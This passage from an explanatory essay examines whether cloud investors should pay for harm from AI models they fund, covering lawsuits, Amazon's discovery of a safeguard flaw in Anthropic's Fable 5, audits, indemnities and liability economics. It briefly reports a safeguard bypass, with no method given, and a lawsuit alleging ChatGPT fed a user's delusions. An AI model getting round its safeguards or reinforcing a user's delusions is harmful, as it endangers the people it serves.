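American states have also sued the developer. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. These suits are about a product and what OpenAI told people about it, so who paid for the training hardly comes up.

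Amazon, a cloud investor, set off the Commerce Department's action. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day.

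The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026) quoted his letter to Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). It argued that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same software weaknesses without any trick.

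Members of Congress understood that Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and lifted the remaining restrictions by the end of the month.

Amazon's conduct shows that an investor will not always keep quiet about its own investment. Amazon's motive is less clear. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, considered two explanations. Amazon's staff may have been genuinely alarmed, or Amazon, which sells competing models, may not have minded seeing Anthropic stumble. The evidence favours the first explanation, since Amazon told Anthropic first and Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' models worried him. But Amazon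 found the flaw by testing a finished product, as any customer could have done, so we can infer little from the episode about what Amazon would do if its technicians noticed something odd during a training run.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for scoring such flaws. This lets the cloud investors help set the standard for Anthropic's safeguards, but it does not make them responsible if the safeguards fail.

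Private claimants have been much more willing to sue the investor. The Associated Press reported that in December 2025 the heirs of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They alleged that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions, and that Microsoft had approved the release of a model knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If they can prove the allegation about Microsoft, it is a far stronger basis for liability than owning shares or servers, because it concerns a decision Microsoft itself made.

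Other suits have had mixed results. Programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of taking code from public GitHub repositories, and lost in the Ninth Circuit (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of harming OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A judge dismissed their antitrust claim but wouldn't let Microsoft move the dispute into private arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

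### Audits and indemnities

The new audit duties apply to a cloud investor mostly when it is also a developer. If C trains a big enough model of its own, Illinois will require it to have an auditor from 2028. That auditor will examine C's plan for its own model and will have no particular reason to ask what C knows about L.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers a wider mix of companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic, and SpaceX rents it chips. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest cloud investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, were not among the six. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could require auditors to examine how an investor handles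 warnings about a partner's model, although nothing public suggests they will.

Companies also shift the cost of harm to one another through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. Under its published terms, AWS can make a customer cover claims arising from the customer's use of its cloud. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's commercial terms similarly require its customers to cover claims that arise from their inputs or from breaking its rules. On standard terms, the cloud provider could pass its losses to the developer, and the developer could try to pass them to the user who misused the model. The big developers have probably negotiated different terms.

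An indemnity doesn't stop victims from suing C, and it covers only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If a court ordered C to pay the whole $2 billion, L might owe C all of it but could pay at most $338 million, or 17%, and that money would have come from C's own investment.

Insurance may not cover the harm either. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not be able to pay for it.

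### Should investors have to pay?

The case for making C answerable is that it profits from the model, can stop the run, and has the money to compensate victims. The money matters for preventing harm as well as for fairness to victims, because a company takes too little care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

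Suppose a $20 million safety measure would cut the chance of the hospital attack from 2% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected damage by 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million, which is more than it costs. But L can lose only $338 million, so the measure would save L about $5 million, and L's managers have a financial reason to skip it. If C had to pay the remaining $1.66 billion, the measure would save C about $25 million. C would then gain by paying for the measure itself or making it a condition of the next credits.

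The main objection to making C pay for the harm is that C doesn't choose the training. It can switch off the machines, but it normally can't tell whether a model is dangerous. If C had to pay for harm from whatever its customers trained, it would demand L's data, test results and perhaps its code, even though C may be training a competing model. A few cloud companies would then decide which research was too risky to host. Smaller clouds might stop serving developers altogether, leaving L with fewer providers to choose from.

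American banks faced a similar problem. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested, in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, that a lender might have to pay for cleaning up a borrower's factory if it could have influenced how the borrower handled its waste. Banks complained that they could no longer lend safely to such businesses. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that hadn't actually taken part in running the business. A similar rule for computing would not make C liable merely because it could stop L's run. The rule's main weakness is that it would also reward C for not looking too closely at the run.

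Making the investor fully liable may lead to more accidents, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed for lenders in 1995. If L causes a disaster it goes bankrupt, so C has to recover the cost of its extra risk in years without a disaster, through higher prices or a larger stake. L's founders then gain less from avoiding a disaster and may take less care. Pitchford's model assumes that the lender can't observe how careful the borrower is, which is a fair assumption for an ordinary bank but less so for a cloud investor with engineers in the developer's offices.

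These objections are strong against making C liable just for renting out machines. They are much weaker against holding C responsible for a model it sells, because C chooses which models to sell and can test them first, as Amazon tested Fable 5. They are also weak if C knew that L was breaking a safety law and didn't report it. A duty to pass specific warnings to a regulator wouldn't require C to inspect L's code.

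The argument from profit supports a different remedy, which the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991. Shareholders would pay for the harm a bankrupt company can't, each in proportion to its stake. With its 12% stake, C would owe about $200 million of the unpaid $1.66 billion. Nobody would have to decide whether C controlled L, and C would have less reason to pry into L's work than if it were liable for the full amount. But investors could avoid the rule by holding something other than shares. For years Amazon held much of its interest in Anthropic as convertible notes, so a rule limited to shareholders would have excluded most of it.
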